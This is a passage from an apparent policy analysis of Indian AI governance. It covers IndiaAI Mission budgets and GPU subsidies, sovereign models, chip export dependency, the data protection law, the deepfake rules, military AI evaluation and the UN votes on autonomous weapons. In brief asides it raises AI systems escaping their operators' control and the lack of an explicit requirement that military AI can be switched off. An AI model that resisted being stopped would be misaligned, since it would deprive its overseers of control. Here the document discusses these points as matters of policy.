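By the end of 2025 the Mission had spent about 276 crore rupees, or 2.7 per cent of its five-year budget, with more than a third of the five years gone. Even if MeitY used all of the Mission's revised 2025-26 budget and its 2026-27 budget, spending would reach about 1,820 crore rupees by March 2027, under a fifth of the five-year total.

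MeitY asked for 2,000 crore for 2026-27 and got half. The finance ministry had already cut MeitY's funds during 2025-26 because MeitY spent too little in the first two quarters. The committee named the Mission among the slow schemes and asked for reasons. It also warned of unrealistic budgets and delays in releasing funds, ThePrint reported.

If the safety pillar turns out to have spent very little, that wouldn't show that officials neglect safety in particular, because they have also been slow to spend on the pillars they care about most. How they divided the money is better evidence of their priorities than how quickly they spend it.

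### How the compute scheme works

Private companies buy and own most of the GPUs that ministers cite. They install them in their own data centres and rent them out through the Mission, and the government pays part of the rent.

MeitY invited companies to apply in August 2024, and 19 had bid by the November deadline. Each bidder offers an hourly price for each type of chip, and the lowest offer, known as L1, sets the rate. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) put the average L1 price after three rounds at nearly 115 rupees per GPU-hour, and the hourly price for an Nvidia H100, a high-end American chip, at around 140 rupees. The suppliers include Jio Platforms, Tata Communications, Yotta and smaller firms such as E2E Networks.

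Startups, researchers, universities and others then apply for time on the chips. They pay an average of about 65 rupees an hour, according to *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026). If this average covers the same mix of chips as the 115-rupee average, the government pays a little over two-fifths of the price.

The Mission first aimed for 10,000 GPUs and had 38,231 by August 2025. A year later Sahdev still gave the figure as more than 38,000. In July 2026 Vaishnaw said India would add more (Times of Oman, *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*, 2026). By October MeitY was running a bidding round for another 10,000.

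The existing chips have too few customers. A senior official told Business Standard in October that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government therefore plans to let the suppliers sell time to anyone in the world at commercial rates, which would be higher than the L1 rate. It has also changed the terms of the new round so that it will buy five years of GPU time from the winners up front and allocate it to applicants as they apply.

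Keeping that promise could cost more than the compute pillar's whole budget. Ten thousand GPUs running continuously for five years provide 438 million GPU-hours, which would cost about 5,040 crore rupees at the average L1 price. At 57 rupees an hour, the L1 price that an official gave as an example for Intel's older Gaudi 2 chip, they would cost about 2,500 crore. MeitY will have to choose cheap chips, pay for only some of the hours, or find more money.

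Sahdev objects to the whole approach. He argues that computing gets cheaper every year without India's help, that a GPU is nearly worthless after about eight years, and that India's real advantage is its languages, 22 of them officially scheduled and hundreds more spoken. On this view, the Datasets Platform deserves far more than its 1.9 per cent of the money. He is probably right about the data. His point about price is weaker if officials are worried about supply, since a chip can be cheap on the world market and still be unavailable to an Indian buyer. But the scheme only partly addresses that worry, because the chips it subsidises are imported.

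### The sovereign models

In January 2025, MeitY called for proposals to build Indian foundation models, the large general models that other products are built on. It received 506 proposals and had picked 20 by August 2026, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Twelve are large multimodal models, which handle speech or images as well as text, and eight are small language models. The applicants keep the intellectual property.

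MeitY described several of the projects to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology:

- Sarvam AI, working with IIT Madras, proposed a model of 70 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) that would be accurate in all 22 scheduled languages. It has since launched models of 30 billion and 105 billion.
- Soket AI is building a 120-billion-parameter model meant for South Asian scripts and, among other things, "defense readiness".
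- Gnani.ai works on speech-to-speech conversation over poor connections. It put its costs at 180 crore and asked the Mission for 110 crore of that, 50 of it in GPU time. It has launched a model.
- Gan.ai proposed a text-to-speech model for 22 Indian and 18 foreign languages.

BharatGen, another recipient, has released multilingual models and plans some with trillions of parameters, according to the Press Information Bureau.

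The government may also take a 1-2% stake in the AI startup Sarvam in return for subsidised compute, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. The stake would be part of a funding round that valued the company at $1.5 billion.

These models are well behind the frontier, and most are not meant to reach it. Bharath Reddy, who analysed the 2026 budget in the Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026), found that the models that reasoned best still came from American and Chinese labs. He described the Indian models as multilingual go-betweens for citizens and public services. A farmer asking about crop insurance by phone in her own language may be better off with one of them than with a stronger American model, but a company that wants an agent to rewrite its software will be better off with the American one.

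Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Training a model of 105 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, using every parameter for each token, would therefore take about 6 × 10^24 operations. That is about a sixteenth of the 10^26 operations at which California's frontier AI law begins to apply to a model. A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, as Soket's design does, would need fewer operations.

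A speech model for government helplines is very unlikely to help anyone design a pathogen or to escape its operators' control. For now, the catastrophic risks India faces come mainly from models built in other countries, so a small budget is easier to defend for testing Indian models than for testing foreign ones. The Mission's published targets do not separate the two kinds of testing.

### What 38,231 GPUs could train

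Could India train a frontier-scale model on the Mission's chips? On paper it could, in under three months. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second. In a large training run it manages perhaps 40 per cent of that, because it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. If all 38,231 GPUs were H100s in one well-connected cluster, then:

1. Each would do 4 × 10^14 operations a second.
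2. Together they would do about 1.53 × 10^19.
3. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 6.5 million seconds, or 76 days.

The run would use 69 million GPU-hours. At the H100's lowest-bid price, it would cost about 970 crore, roughly a fifth of the compute pillar. Reddy found that more than 85 per cent of a compute subsidy of over 1,100 crore had gone to Indian generative models. He calls the money disbursed, but the whole Mission had spent only 276 crore a month earlier, so he must mean sanctioned. The government has therefore promised about as much as a single run of this size would cost, divided among at least seven teams.

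The real capacity is much lower than the example suggests, partly because the chips are mixed. The first bidding round brought in 18,693 GPUs, of which 12,896 were H100s and 1,480 were H200s, a similar chip with more memory. Others came from AMD, and the Mission's suppliers have also offered chips from Intel, Amazon and Google. Engineers have to adapt their software for each make. In an ordinary training run, the chips also exchange results after every step, so the faster chips sit idle until the slower ones finish.

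The chips are also spread across 15 approved suppliers, by ANI's count, each with its own data centres, and the links between cities are far slower than the cables inside one building. Other projects use the chips too. By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects for subsidised compute, and all of them would have to stop for 76 days.

Smaller groups of chips give a more realistic picture. The Mission plans a secure cluster of 3,000 GPUs for sovereign and strategic uses, and the government has ordered a system of about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 × 10^18 operations a second) for a state data centre in Delhi. These are the times for the same run at the same 40 per cent:

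| Chips | Days for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| All 38,231, if they were H100s in one place | 76 |
| The 14,376 H100s and H200s from the first round, in one place | 201 |
| The planned cluster of 3,000, if they are H100-class | 965 |
| The 1.1-exaflop system in Delhi | 2,630 |

Newer chips would shorten the third figure, perhaps by half or more. The fourth figure assumes the government measured the system's speed the way Nvidia measures an H100's. If the government used a different method, the fourth figure could be worse.

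The government told Parliament it had sanctioned 9.3 million GPU-hours for the 237 projects, an amount that all 38,231 GPUs could supply in ten days. At the average L1 price, those hours are worth only about ₹107 crore, a tenth of the subsidy that Reddy reported. The figure therefore probably leaves out most of the time promised to the model builders, which would make it a poor measure of how India uses its chips.

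Chips are only part of the gap. A leading lab also uses a lot of computing on experiments before the final training run and on serving customers after it. It has unpublished methods that get more out of each operation, staff who have done several such runs, and money. Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026) puts Indian investment at about one-fiftieth of American investment, a gap that no plausible increase in the Mission's budget would close.

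MeitY seems to accept this. According to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026), its officials saw no reason in September 2026 for India to slow down, since the country's focus was on applications. They added that the government was concerned about AI safety and that a duty to report incidents already existed. This is a reasonable answer to calls for a pause in frontier training, because India does little such training, but it doesn't address the risks of using frontier models developed by others.

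### The dependency that remains

India does not make GPUs of this kind. American firms design most of them, and a Taiwanese company manufactures the most advanced. US export law covers them wherever they are made because they rely on American technology, so the US government can require a licence for a shipment from Taiwan to Mumbai.

The United States came close to rationing India's supply of advanced AI chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips freely, while China and other rivals could buy almost none. India was in the middle group, where each country would have been limited to roughly 50,000 top-end chips through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and for companies that Washington approved. The Trump administration withdrew the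 rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect.

The Mission's 38,231 GPUs would have fitted under that limit but left little room for other chips, including those private data centres need. The episode also showed Indian officials that a foreign government could limit their plans, and then lift the limit, without India having a say in either decision.

If chip exports to India were banned, GPUs already in Indian data centres would keep running, and India would feel the loss over several years as they aged and their owners couldn't replace them. Access to a foreign model over the internet, by contrast, can end in an afternoon. A stock of chips therefore gives India real protection, but only while the chips remain usable.

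The government is also offering a tax holiday until 2047 to any foreign company that serves cloud customers around the world from Indian data centres, a MeitY official told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. This should bring investment and jobs, but it would do less to give India control over the infrastructure. If the US government ordered an American company to stop serving an Indian ministry, having the servers in India would not help. Indian police could enter the data centre, but the machines would still need the company's software and staff.

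The Mission has agreements with Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Intel and OpenAI. MeitY told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that its partnerships would help "ensure tech sovereignty". Deals with foreign companies don't obviously do that, but MeitY explained that its policy was a "dual approach" of using foreign AI while building Indian capabilities, with the aim of depending less on foreign platforms over time.

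The largest sums go to making chips in India. In July 2026 the Cabinet approved 1.27 lakh crore rupees (127,000 crore) for a second semiconductor programme, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). That is 12 times the IndiaAI Mission's total budget and about 6,200 times the budget of its safety pillar. The 2026-27 budget allocates 8,000 crore to the first semiconductor programme and 1,000 crore to the Mission, according to PRS Legislative Research, which analyses budgets for members of Parliament. By August 2026 the government had approved 12 projects, and three had begun commercial production.

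Chip factories cost far more than safety research, so the ratio of 6,200 exaggerates the difference in concern. The government also wants the factories for jobs and exports. But it has said explicitly that they are meant to make supply chains resilient for national security and to reduce dependence on overseas technology. Dependency therefore meets all three parts of the test.

### Pax Silica

India has also responded to dependency by joining Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that aims to secure the supply of what AI needs, from minerals to chips, and to rely less on China. It joined at the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, according to the Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). In June it was one of 35 countries in a wider American effort, Deccan Chronicle reported in *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026). In November India, the United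 States and eight other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, agreeing to treat the protection of critical technology supply chains as a shared task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

Membership probably makes Washington less likely to ration India's chips again, since cutting off a partner in a pact about secure supply would be awkward. But membership gives India no power to stop the United States, which leads the group and whose export rules India has most reason to worry about.

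Business Standard's *The import factor* (2026) calls the pact a new dilemma for India because India also depends on China. China supplies most of India's rare earth magnets, which are used in electric vehicles and other products, and has used export controls of its own. India wants strategic autonomy, so it would prefer not to choose between its chip supplier and its magnet supplier. By signing twice in a year, it has leaned towards the United States, at least in this field.

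### What a budget leaves out

MeitY's accounts would not show any secret work the security bodies do on AI risk. Civilian safety work can also be funded under other headings. CERT-In has its own budget, universities pay many researchers' salaries, and a safety team could apply for the Mission's GPUs like any other applicant.

Some of the best protections cost the government little. The 2020 trusted-source rule for telecom equipment was cheap because the operators had to do the work. The Economic Survey's proposal to make developers publish the results of dangerous-capability tests would be cheap for much the same reason. Research need not cost much either. If a good researcher with some computing time costs 50 lakh (5 million) rupees a year, 20.46 crore would pay for a team of 20 for two years. That team could test whether the leading foreign models help with pathogens or cyberattacks, if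 their developers allow it.

So the 0.2 per cent does not by itself show that the government is indifferent to catastrophe. The choice of work is stronger evidence, because MeitY could have hired such a team with the money it had, but its targets for 2025-26 were a framework for ethical AI and eight tools to go with it.

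## What the data protection law and online content rules cover

Two sets of binding rules affect AI in India most directly. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 governs how organisations handle information about identifiable people. The IT Rules for online platforms, which MeitY amended in February 2026, govern realistic images, video and audio made with AI. Neither imposes duties that depend on an AI model's capabilities.

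### Who the Act binds, and from when

*The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (India Code, 2023) puts most duties on the "data fiduciary", meaning any person, company or public body that decides why and how to process personal data. The Act covers processing in India, and processing abroad if it is connected with offering goods or services to people in India. A chatbot company in San Francisco with customers in Pune therefore has to comply, but a foreign laboratory that only trains on Indian data abroad and offers nothing in India does not.

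A data holder needs the person's consent to process personal data, or one of several other grounds, such as a medical emergency, employment or a state benefit. Consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and it covers only the data that the stated purpose requires. The Act gives the example of a telemedicine app that asks for a user's phone contacts. Even if she agrees, her consent doesn't cover them, because the app doesn't need them to provide telemedicine. People can withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it.

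The Data Protection Board can fine a data holder up to 250 crore rupees (about $30 million at the 2024 exchange rate) for poor security, and up to 200 crore for failing to report a breach. These limits don't rise with a company's revenue. The 250 crore maximum is about a quarter of what a frontier-scale training run would cost on the IndiaAI Mission's chips. Fines go to the government, not to victims. The Act will also repeal section 43A of the Information Technology Act, which lets people claim compensation from companies that carelessly lose their sensitive data.

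Very little of the data protection law applies yet. The government's commencement notice and MeitY's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) set the start dates. According to the Press Information Bureau, the ministry completed the rules after receiving 6,915 comments.

| Start date | What begins |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Definitions, the Board, the power to make rules, a change to the Right to Information Act |
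| November 2026 | Registration of consent managers, companies through which people can give and withdraw consent in one place |
| May 2027 | Consent, security and breach duties, individual rights, exemptions, transfer controls, fines |

The Data Protection Board of India exists in law but has had no chairperson or members. MeitY invited applications for a chairperson and four members in May 2026. The appointments were still not final on 14 November, according to an official cited in Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). Verma (2026), in *DPDP Dilemma*, points out that consent managers could apply to the Board from 13 November, when those posts were still vacant.

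Companies are already preparing for the May 2027 compliance deadline. The State Bank of India, the country's largest lender, aimed to comply with the Digital Personal Data Protection (DPDP) Act by December 2026, according to Business Standard's *SBI aims for DPDP compliance by December, ahead of May 2027 deadline* (2026).

### What AI developers may use

The Act does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, or that someone had a legal duty to publish. A developer can train a model on a woman's public blog without telling her, but the Act still applies if a former colleague posts her medical history. Software that collects billions of web pages can't easily separate the two kinds of data.

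The Act also exempts processing necessary for research, archiving or statistics, as long as nobody uses the data to make a decision about a particular person. The researcher must meet basic standards, such as keeping the data secure and using no more of it than the work requires.

The Act doesn't define research. A company could argue that training a general-purpose model qualifies, because training involves no decision about any individual. A user could reply that the company is building a product to sell. If the Board and the courts accept the company's argument, much of AI training will fall outside the Act.

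When a person withdraws consent, the company must stop processing their data and erase it, unless a law requires the company to keep it. Deleting a database record is easy, but removing what a model has learned from it is difficult and may require retraining the model. The Act does not mention trained models, so it is unclear whether deleting the record is enough.

The government can also excuse startups and other classes of data holder from the duties to give notice, ensure accuracy and erase data. For the first five years it can exempt any data holder from any provision, which would be an easy way to help Indian model builders.

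Large data holders will have extra duties if the government designates them as "significant". The grounds include the volume and sensitivity of their data and risks to electoral democracy, public order and the security of the state. A designated company must appoint a data protection officer based in India, hire an independent auditor, and carry out an audit and an impact assessment every year.

Under the Rules, the company must also verify that the algorithmic software it uses to host, share or otherwise handle personal data is "not likely to pose a risk to the rights of Data Principals", the people whom the data describes. This is the closest that the Act or the Rules come to a safety test for AI. Because the check concerns the rights of the people whose data the company handles, it might catch a recommendation system that reveals users' illnesses to advertisers but miss a model that could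 guide a novice through breaking into a hospital network.

### Data as a national resource

Some Indian policymakers regard data as a national resource and think the country has an interest in it beyond each person's privacy. Several provisions of the Act and Rules fit this idea, though neither uses the phrase "national resource".

By default, companies may send personal data to any country. The government can restrict transfers to countries it names, and can set conditions on giving the data to a foreign state or a body that state controls. It can also order large data holders to keep certain kinds of personal data in India, on the advice of a committee that must include MeitY officials. Privacy alone does not explain that last power, because the order applies even if a person consents to having her data stored abroad.

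These powers are much weaker than public ownership. They give India no share of the profits that foreign companies make from its data, so they only partly address the complaint that some writers call "data colonialism".

They also apply only to data, not to what developers make from it. A foreign company could train a model in a Mumbai data centre, keep all the records there as ordered, and send the finished model to California. The government might argue that the model itself contains personal data, since models sometimes reproduce passages they were trained on, but neither the Act nor the Rules settles the point.

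### A foreign model and an attack on a hospital

Suppose the whole Act is in force and an American company runs a popular chatbot in India. The company trains its next model on Indian users' conversations, and a criminal later uses that model to attack a hospital in Delhi.

The Act applies to the first step. The company has to tell users that it wants their conversations for training and normally needs their consent. If it doesn't ask, the Board can fine it up to ₹50 crore. After at least two fines, the Board can also advise the government to block the service in India. Sending the conversations to California is lawful unless the government has restricted it.

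The Act does not regulate the company's decision to release the model. It does not require the company to test whether the model can find flaws in software, or to tell anyone if it discovers that the model can.

The criminal then locks the hospital out of its patient records. Loss of access counts as a breach of personal data, so the Act applies again, but this time the duties fall on the hospital. It must tell the Board and every affected patient without delay, and send the Board a fuller report within 72 hours. If its security was poor, it could face the 250-crore fine. The criminal could go to prison for hacking under the Information Technology Act. The AI company has no duty to the patients under the data protection law, because it never held their records.

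If the criminal attacked a power company's control system and blacked out a whole state, the harm could be far greater. But the data protection law might not apply, because an attack that leaves customer records untouched is not a breach of personal data. CERT-In's six-hour reporting rule would still apply to the company.

The Rules could help investigators after an attack. Data holders must keep personal data, traffic data and processing logs for at least a year, even if a user deletes her account, and the government can demand them on security grounds. Investigators might learn from the chatbot's logs who asked for help with the attack and what the model answered. But the logs are most useful if the criminal used the company's service from India. Conversations with a user abroad may fall outside the Act, and a criminal who runs a downloaded model on his own computer leaves no logs with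 anyone else.

The company could have avoided every problem with its training data by leaving out Indian users' conversations, and the model would probably have been just as good at hacking.

### The February 2026 rules on synthetic content

The amended IT Rules, in force since 20 February 2026, are India's firmest AI-specific rules. A platform that ignores them risks losing its "safe harbour", the legal protection from liability for what its users post.

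The amendments define "synthetically generated information" as audio, images or video created or altered by computer that seem real and that people would probably take for a real person or event. The definition excludes routine good-faith editing, ordinary documents and some technical improvements to existing material. It also excludes AI-written text, as Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* notes, although older duties on unlawful text still apply.

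A platform must now remove unlawful content within three hours of a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised official, according to Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*. The previous limit was 36 hours. The new deadline applies to all unlawful content, whether or not AI produced it. Platforms have two hours to act on a complaint about sexual images or impersonation. Lawful synthetic content must carry a clear label and permanent metadata, and the largest social media platforms must ask users to declare it and must check their declarations.

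Nanda (2026), in *Regulating Artificially Generated Media*, sets out four kinds of synthetic content that services must try to block by technical means:

- sexual abuse material, obscene content and invasions of privacy
- false documents and records
- deceptive portrayals of people or events
- material on preparing or obtaining explosives, arms or ammunition

The entry on explosives comes closest to a rule about dangerous knowledge. Because of the definition, it covers a lifelike AI video of a man building a bomb but not the same instructions written by a chatbot. The list doesn't mention pathogens or malicious software.

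Nanda also objects that platforms can meet a three-hour deadline only with automated filters, which often misread satire and handle Indian languages badly. He therefore expects platforms to remove too much. He warns that a service may have to reveal a user's identity to a complainant without any judge or official reviewing the request.

MeitY may soon be able to add requirements quickly. In August 2026 it was considering a rule that would make its advisories and guidelines binding on intermediaries, an official said in Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). In principle, the ministry could then issue an advisory on testing frontier models and enforce it. But it would first have to show that a model's developer is an intermediary, and the committee that drafted the Guidelines found it unclear whether developers are.

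### How much the silence on catastrophe means

Both laws treat AI as a source of harm to individuals, a threat to public order and a reason to control data. Neither names a catastrophe caused by AI, so they fail even the first part of the three-part test.

The data protection Act is a privacy law and was never meant to prevent AI disasters. Surya (2023), in *The Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2023*, observed that the July 2023 bill did not regulate the risks of harm from data processing in general. The Act's omission of runaway AI is therefore almost no evidence of what officials feared.

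That reply is weaker for the content rules, because MeitY wrote them with AI in mind, three months after the Guidelines had warned about loss of control. The ministry chose to act on deepfakes, which were already hurting people. That choice fits its preference for evidence of harm, but it may also reflect the limits of its powers, since rules for online platforms are poorly suited to requiring safety tests for models. The planned AI law will be better evidence of the ministry's priorities.

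Critics of the data protection Act worry that its exemptions strengthen the state. Daily Excelsior's *Data usage and ground-rules* reported this criticism as soon as the Act received the President's assent. The government can exempt any state body from the whole Act on grounds such as security or public order. It can demand data from companies and, where security is at stake, forbid them to tell the person concerned. It also appoints the members of the Data Protection Board for renewable two-year terms, which Surya thought might weaken their independence.

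The Act has already made officials harder to scrutinise. Its change to the Right to Information Act took effect in November 2025, and critics called it a serious threat to transparency, according to Scroll's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* (2025). The old clause let authorities withhold personal information only in some circumstances, and required them to release it if a larger public interest justified that. The new clause lets them withhold any personal information, though another provision still allows them to release it if the public interest outweighs the harm. The Act may also hinder reporters because it has no clear exemption for investigative journalism, lawyers warned in Business Standard's *DPDP Act lacks clear safeguards for investigative journalism* (2026).

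Some exemption for security work is reasonable, since the police can't ask a suspected terrorist for consent. But the Act already has a narrower exemption for criminal investigations, which waives consent while still requiring investigators to keep the data secure. A security agency with the full exemption doesn't have even that duty. It could train a powerful model on millions of citizens' records without an audit or a check on its algorithms, and the Act would not require it to tell anyone if the records leaked.

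## Military doctrine, autonomous weapons and nuclear command

The Defence Ministry has published more about what it wants AI to do than about how AI could go wrong. When it discusses failure, it mostly means systems that make mistakes or that an enemy has tampered with. Indian diplomats have had to address a wider range of issues, because the United Nations has asked governments to vote on autonomous weapons since 2023 and on AI in nuclear command in 2025.

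### How the forces judge an AI system

Two bodies run military AI policy. The Defence AI Council gives strategic guidance, and the Defence AI Project Agency helps the three services adopt the technology (Gowri, 2025, *Blue Yonder*). The defence ministry has earmarked 100 crore rupees a year for the agency's projects, nearly five times what the IndiaAI Mission set aside for safety over five years.

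The main public text on AI failure is the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework. General Anil Chauhan, then Chief of Defence Staff, and Samir Kamat, the head of DRDO, launched it on 17 October 2024. The Week's *Defence ops to get smarter* (2024) describes it as part of a plan to bring trustworthy AI into critical defence operations. The framework has five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. It sets criteria for each and gives developers and evaluators guidelines for meeting them.

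An evaluator testing a program that identifies tanks in drone footage might first run it on images taken at night, in dust and in snow. She might then try to fool it with painted patterns or decoys, and look for signs that someone had planted false examples in its training data. Transparency would mean that the officer using the program could see why it marked a shape as a tank. Fairness and privacy have little bearing on identifying tanks, but they would matter for face recognition at a checkpoint.

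Chauhan had similar worries at the launch. IndiaAI reported him saying that recent wars had shown how AI was changing combat, and The Pioneer's *CDS launches framework for trustworthy AI in defence* (2024) reported that he wanted Indian systems to withstand enemy attacks. So he feared both that India would fall behind and that an adversary would turn India's AI against it.

None of the five principles requires that people keep control of a system. The US Defense Department's own five principles, adopted in 2020, include one called "governable", which requires that people be able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in ways they did not intend. A careful Indian evaluator would test for an off switch as part of safety. But a system can pass every test of accuracy and resistance to tampering and still be hard to stop once it is running, so the ability to stop it needs a separate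 test.

Indian diplomats now cite the framework abroad. In October 2026 Kamaljeet Sehrawat, a member of Parliament from the ruling party, told the UN committee on disarmament that India had "a domestic framework for evaluating the trustworthiness of AI in defence", according to Prokerala's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation*. Her claim is fair with respect to reliability. Under the three-part test, however, the framework offers measures against ordinary malfunction and sabotage, but its principles do not mention any catastrophe.

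The services' own plans mostly list uses for AI. The Army's roadmap for 2026-27, as officials described it to reporters, includes drone swarms, face recognition, chatbots and software that summarises documents. The Navy and the Air Force have set up their own AI centres. The Army was due to release a new land warfare doctrine on 23 October 2026, and Amar Ujala's *अब जमीन पर बदलेंगे जंग के मायने* (2026) previewed it as a blueprint for everything from drones to digital war.

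In February 2025 the ministry cancelled contracts for 400 Army drones because the drones contained Chinese electronics. A flight controller with a hidden flaw could reveal a drone's position or let an enemy take it over, and a buyer who can't inspect the part has no good way to rule that out. Ranjan (2026), a civil servant, extends this argument to software in *Algorithms are the new ammunition. Atmanirbharta now means owning the code* (*atmanirbharta* is Hindi for self-reliance). Ranjan points to some 650 contracts between the ministry's innovation scheme and startups as evidence that India has the pieces of a sovereign defence AI. As with civilian models, owning a system does not ensure that it will behave in war as it did in trials.

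### AI in Operation Sindoor

In May 2025 India attacked sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist town in Indian Kashmir. The operation, called Sindoor, led to four days of fighting with missiles, drones and aircraft.

Official accounts of AI in that fighting describe successes. The best-known system is Akashteer, the Army's automated air-defence network. It combines data from many radars into one picture, identifies hostile objects and passes targets to the gun or missile unit best placed to hit them. The government credited it with stopping Pakistani drones and missiles. In October 2025 Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who had run the Army's information systems during the operation, said that the operation had used 23 software applications and that AI-assisted work to locate enemy equipment had been 94 per cent accurate.

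That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the Army counted. If the software located 200 radars and launchers, it got about 12 of them wrong. Analysts with a day could check all 200 against satellite images, but an air-defence crew has seconds. The public accounts do not describe the errors, or any occasion when an officer overruled the software. The government also uses these accounts to deter Pakistan and sell Indian weapons, and listing the software's faults would help with neither.

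Speed is a benefit in these accounts, but Sujan Chinoy of the ministry-funded Manohar Parrikar Institute has discussed its drawbacks. In September 2026 he told the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing, that AI leaves less time for decisions and creates new vulnerabilities, so the world urgently needs norms for it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Expert Urges Global Norms for Military AI Ahead of Battlefield Deployment* (2026).

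### Three votes on autonomous weapons

A lethal autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets without a further human decision. One example is a drone that circles a valley for hours and dives on whatever its software identifies as a rocket launcher.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts landmines and incendiary weapons. An Indian ambassador, Amandeep Singh Gill, chaired the treaty's expert group on the subject in 2017 and 2018. The CCW's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

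In 2023 Austria and other countries frustrated with the slow pace of talks in Geneva took the issue of autonomous weapons to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. Disarmament resolutions go first to the Assembly's First Committee and then to the full Assembly. The counts below come from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, the General Assembly's 2023 and 2024 records, both titled *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and two announcements by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

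| Date | Body | For | Against | Abstained | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | First Committee | 164 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| 22 December 2023 | General Assembly | 152 | 4 | 11 | Against |
| 5 November 2024 | First Committee | 161 | 3 | 13 | Abstained |
| 2 December 2024 | General Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 | Abstained |
| 6 November 2025 | First Committee | 156 | 5 | 8 | For |

In two years India went from being one of five opponents of UN resolutions on autonomous weapons to a supporter. The Permanent Mission of India's *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster* (2024) explains why India abstained in 2024. It calls the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons the right forum because it balances "military necessity and humanitarian imperatives", and says parallel talks would waste effort. The 2024 resolution set up talks in New York for all UN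 members, and India abstained separately on two of its paragraphs for these reasons. India voted against another paragraph because it introduced "contentious concepts on which there is no agreement". It wanted governments to agree first on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon.

Russia voted against the same resolution. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) calls the text's goal unacceptable and lists ten paragraphs that Russia opposed individually. India had voted with Russia the year before, but its objections in 2024 were narrower.

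The 2025 resolution asked the CCW itself to finish the elements of an agreement, with a view to later negotiations. India voted for it and thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns, according to the Permanent Mission of India's *India's Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster* (2025). Its diplomats repeated that the CCW was the right forum and noted that the experts there were working "without prejudging" the kind of agreement that would result.

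India still objected to a reference to human rights law, and it explained its objection further when it voted that month for a broader resolution on AI in the military domain. The Permanent Mission of India's *India’s Explanations of Vote (POST VOTING)* (2025) states that India accepts no duties under human rights law in armed conflict, including when it uses AI, and that only the laws of war apply. Those laws let soldiers kill enemy fighters but require them to spare civilians as far as they can, while human rights law protects life more broadly and can give a victim's family a claim against the state. India has used its army against insurgents at home, where lawyers find the two bodies of law hardest to separate, so the distinction probably matters to it for reasons unrelated to AI.

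By late 2026 the Geneva talks had addressed part of the complaint about definitions. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries agreed in September on a text defining these weapons. In November the CCW's review conference agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years, a decision India could have blocked but did not. Some governments had refused the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), and campaigners called the result watered down. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blamed American and Russian opposition for the lack of a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

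### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. India did not endorse the call to action from The Hague in February 2023, which about 60 governments supported, including the United States and China. It also did not endorse the Seoul blueprint of September 2024, which 61 governments supported but China did not. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the agreed text. The United States and China both declined, and India appears not to have signed either.

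All three texts were voluntary, so a fear of binding limits can't be the whole explanation. India may dislike having a few hosts write a draft and invite everyone else to sign. In June 2026 it co-sponsored informal UN talks on military AI in Geneva, which the same two countries, the Netherlands and South Korea, convened with the UN's disarmament office. NDTV reported that Ambassador Charanjeet Singh told the meeting that human judgement and oversight must be preserved "throughout the AI lifecycle". India was willing to state at the UN a position close to what the summits had asked for.

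But the June talks were only an exchange of views, and India acted as a government would if it wanted to look responsible while keeping every option open.

### Minutes of warning

Missiles in South Asia travel short distances. On a simple ballistic path, a missile that lands a distance R away is in the air for about √(2R/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This ignores air resistance, engine burn time and the Earth's curvature, but is accurate to within a minute or two at these distances.

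| Path | Distance | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| Lahore to Delhi | 430 km | 5 minutes |
| Islamabad to Delhi | 700 km | 6 minutes |
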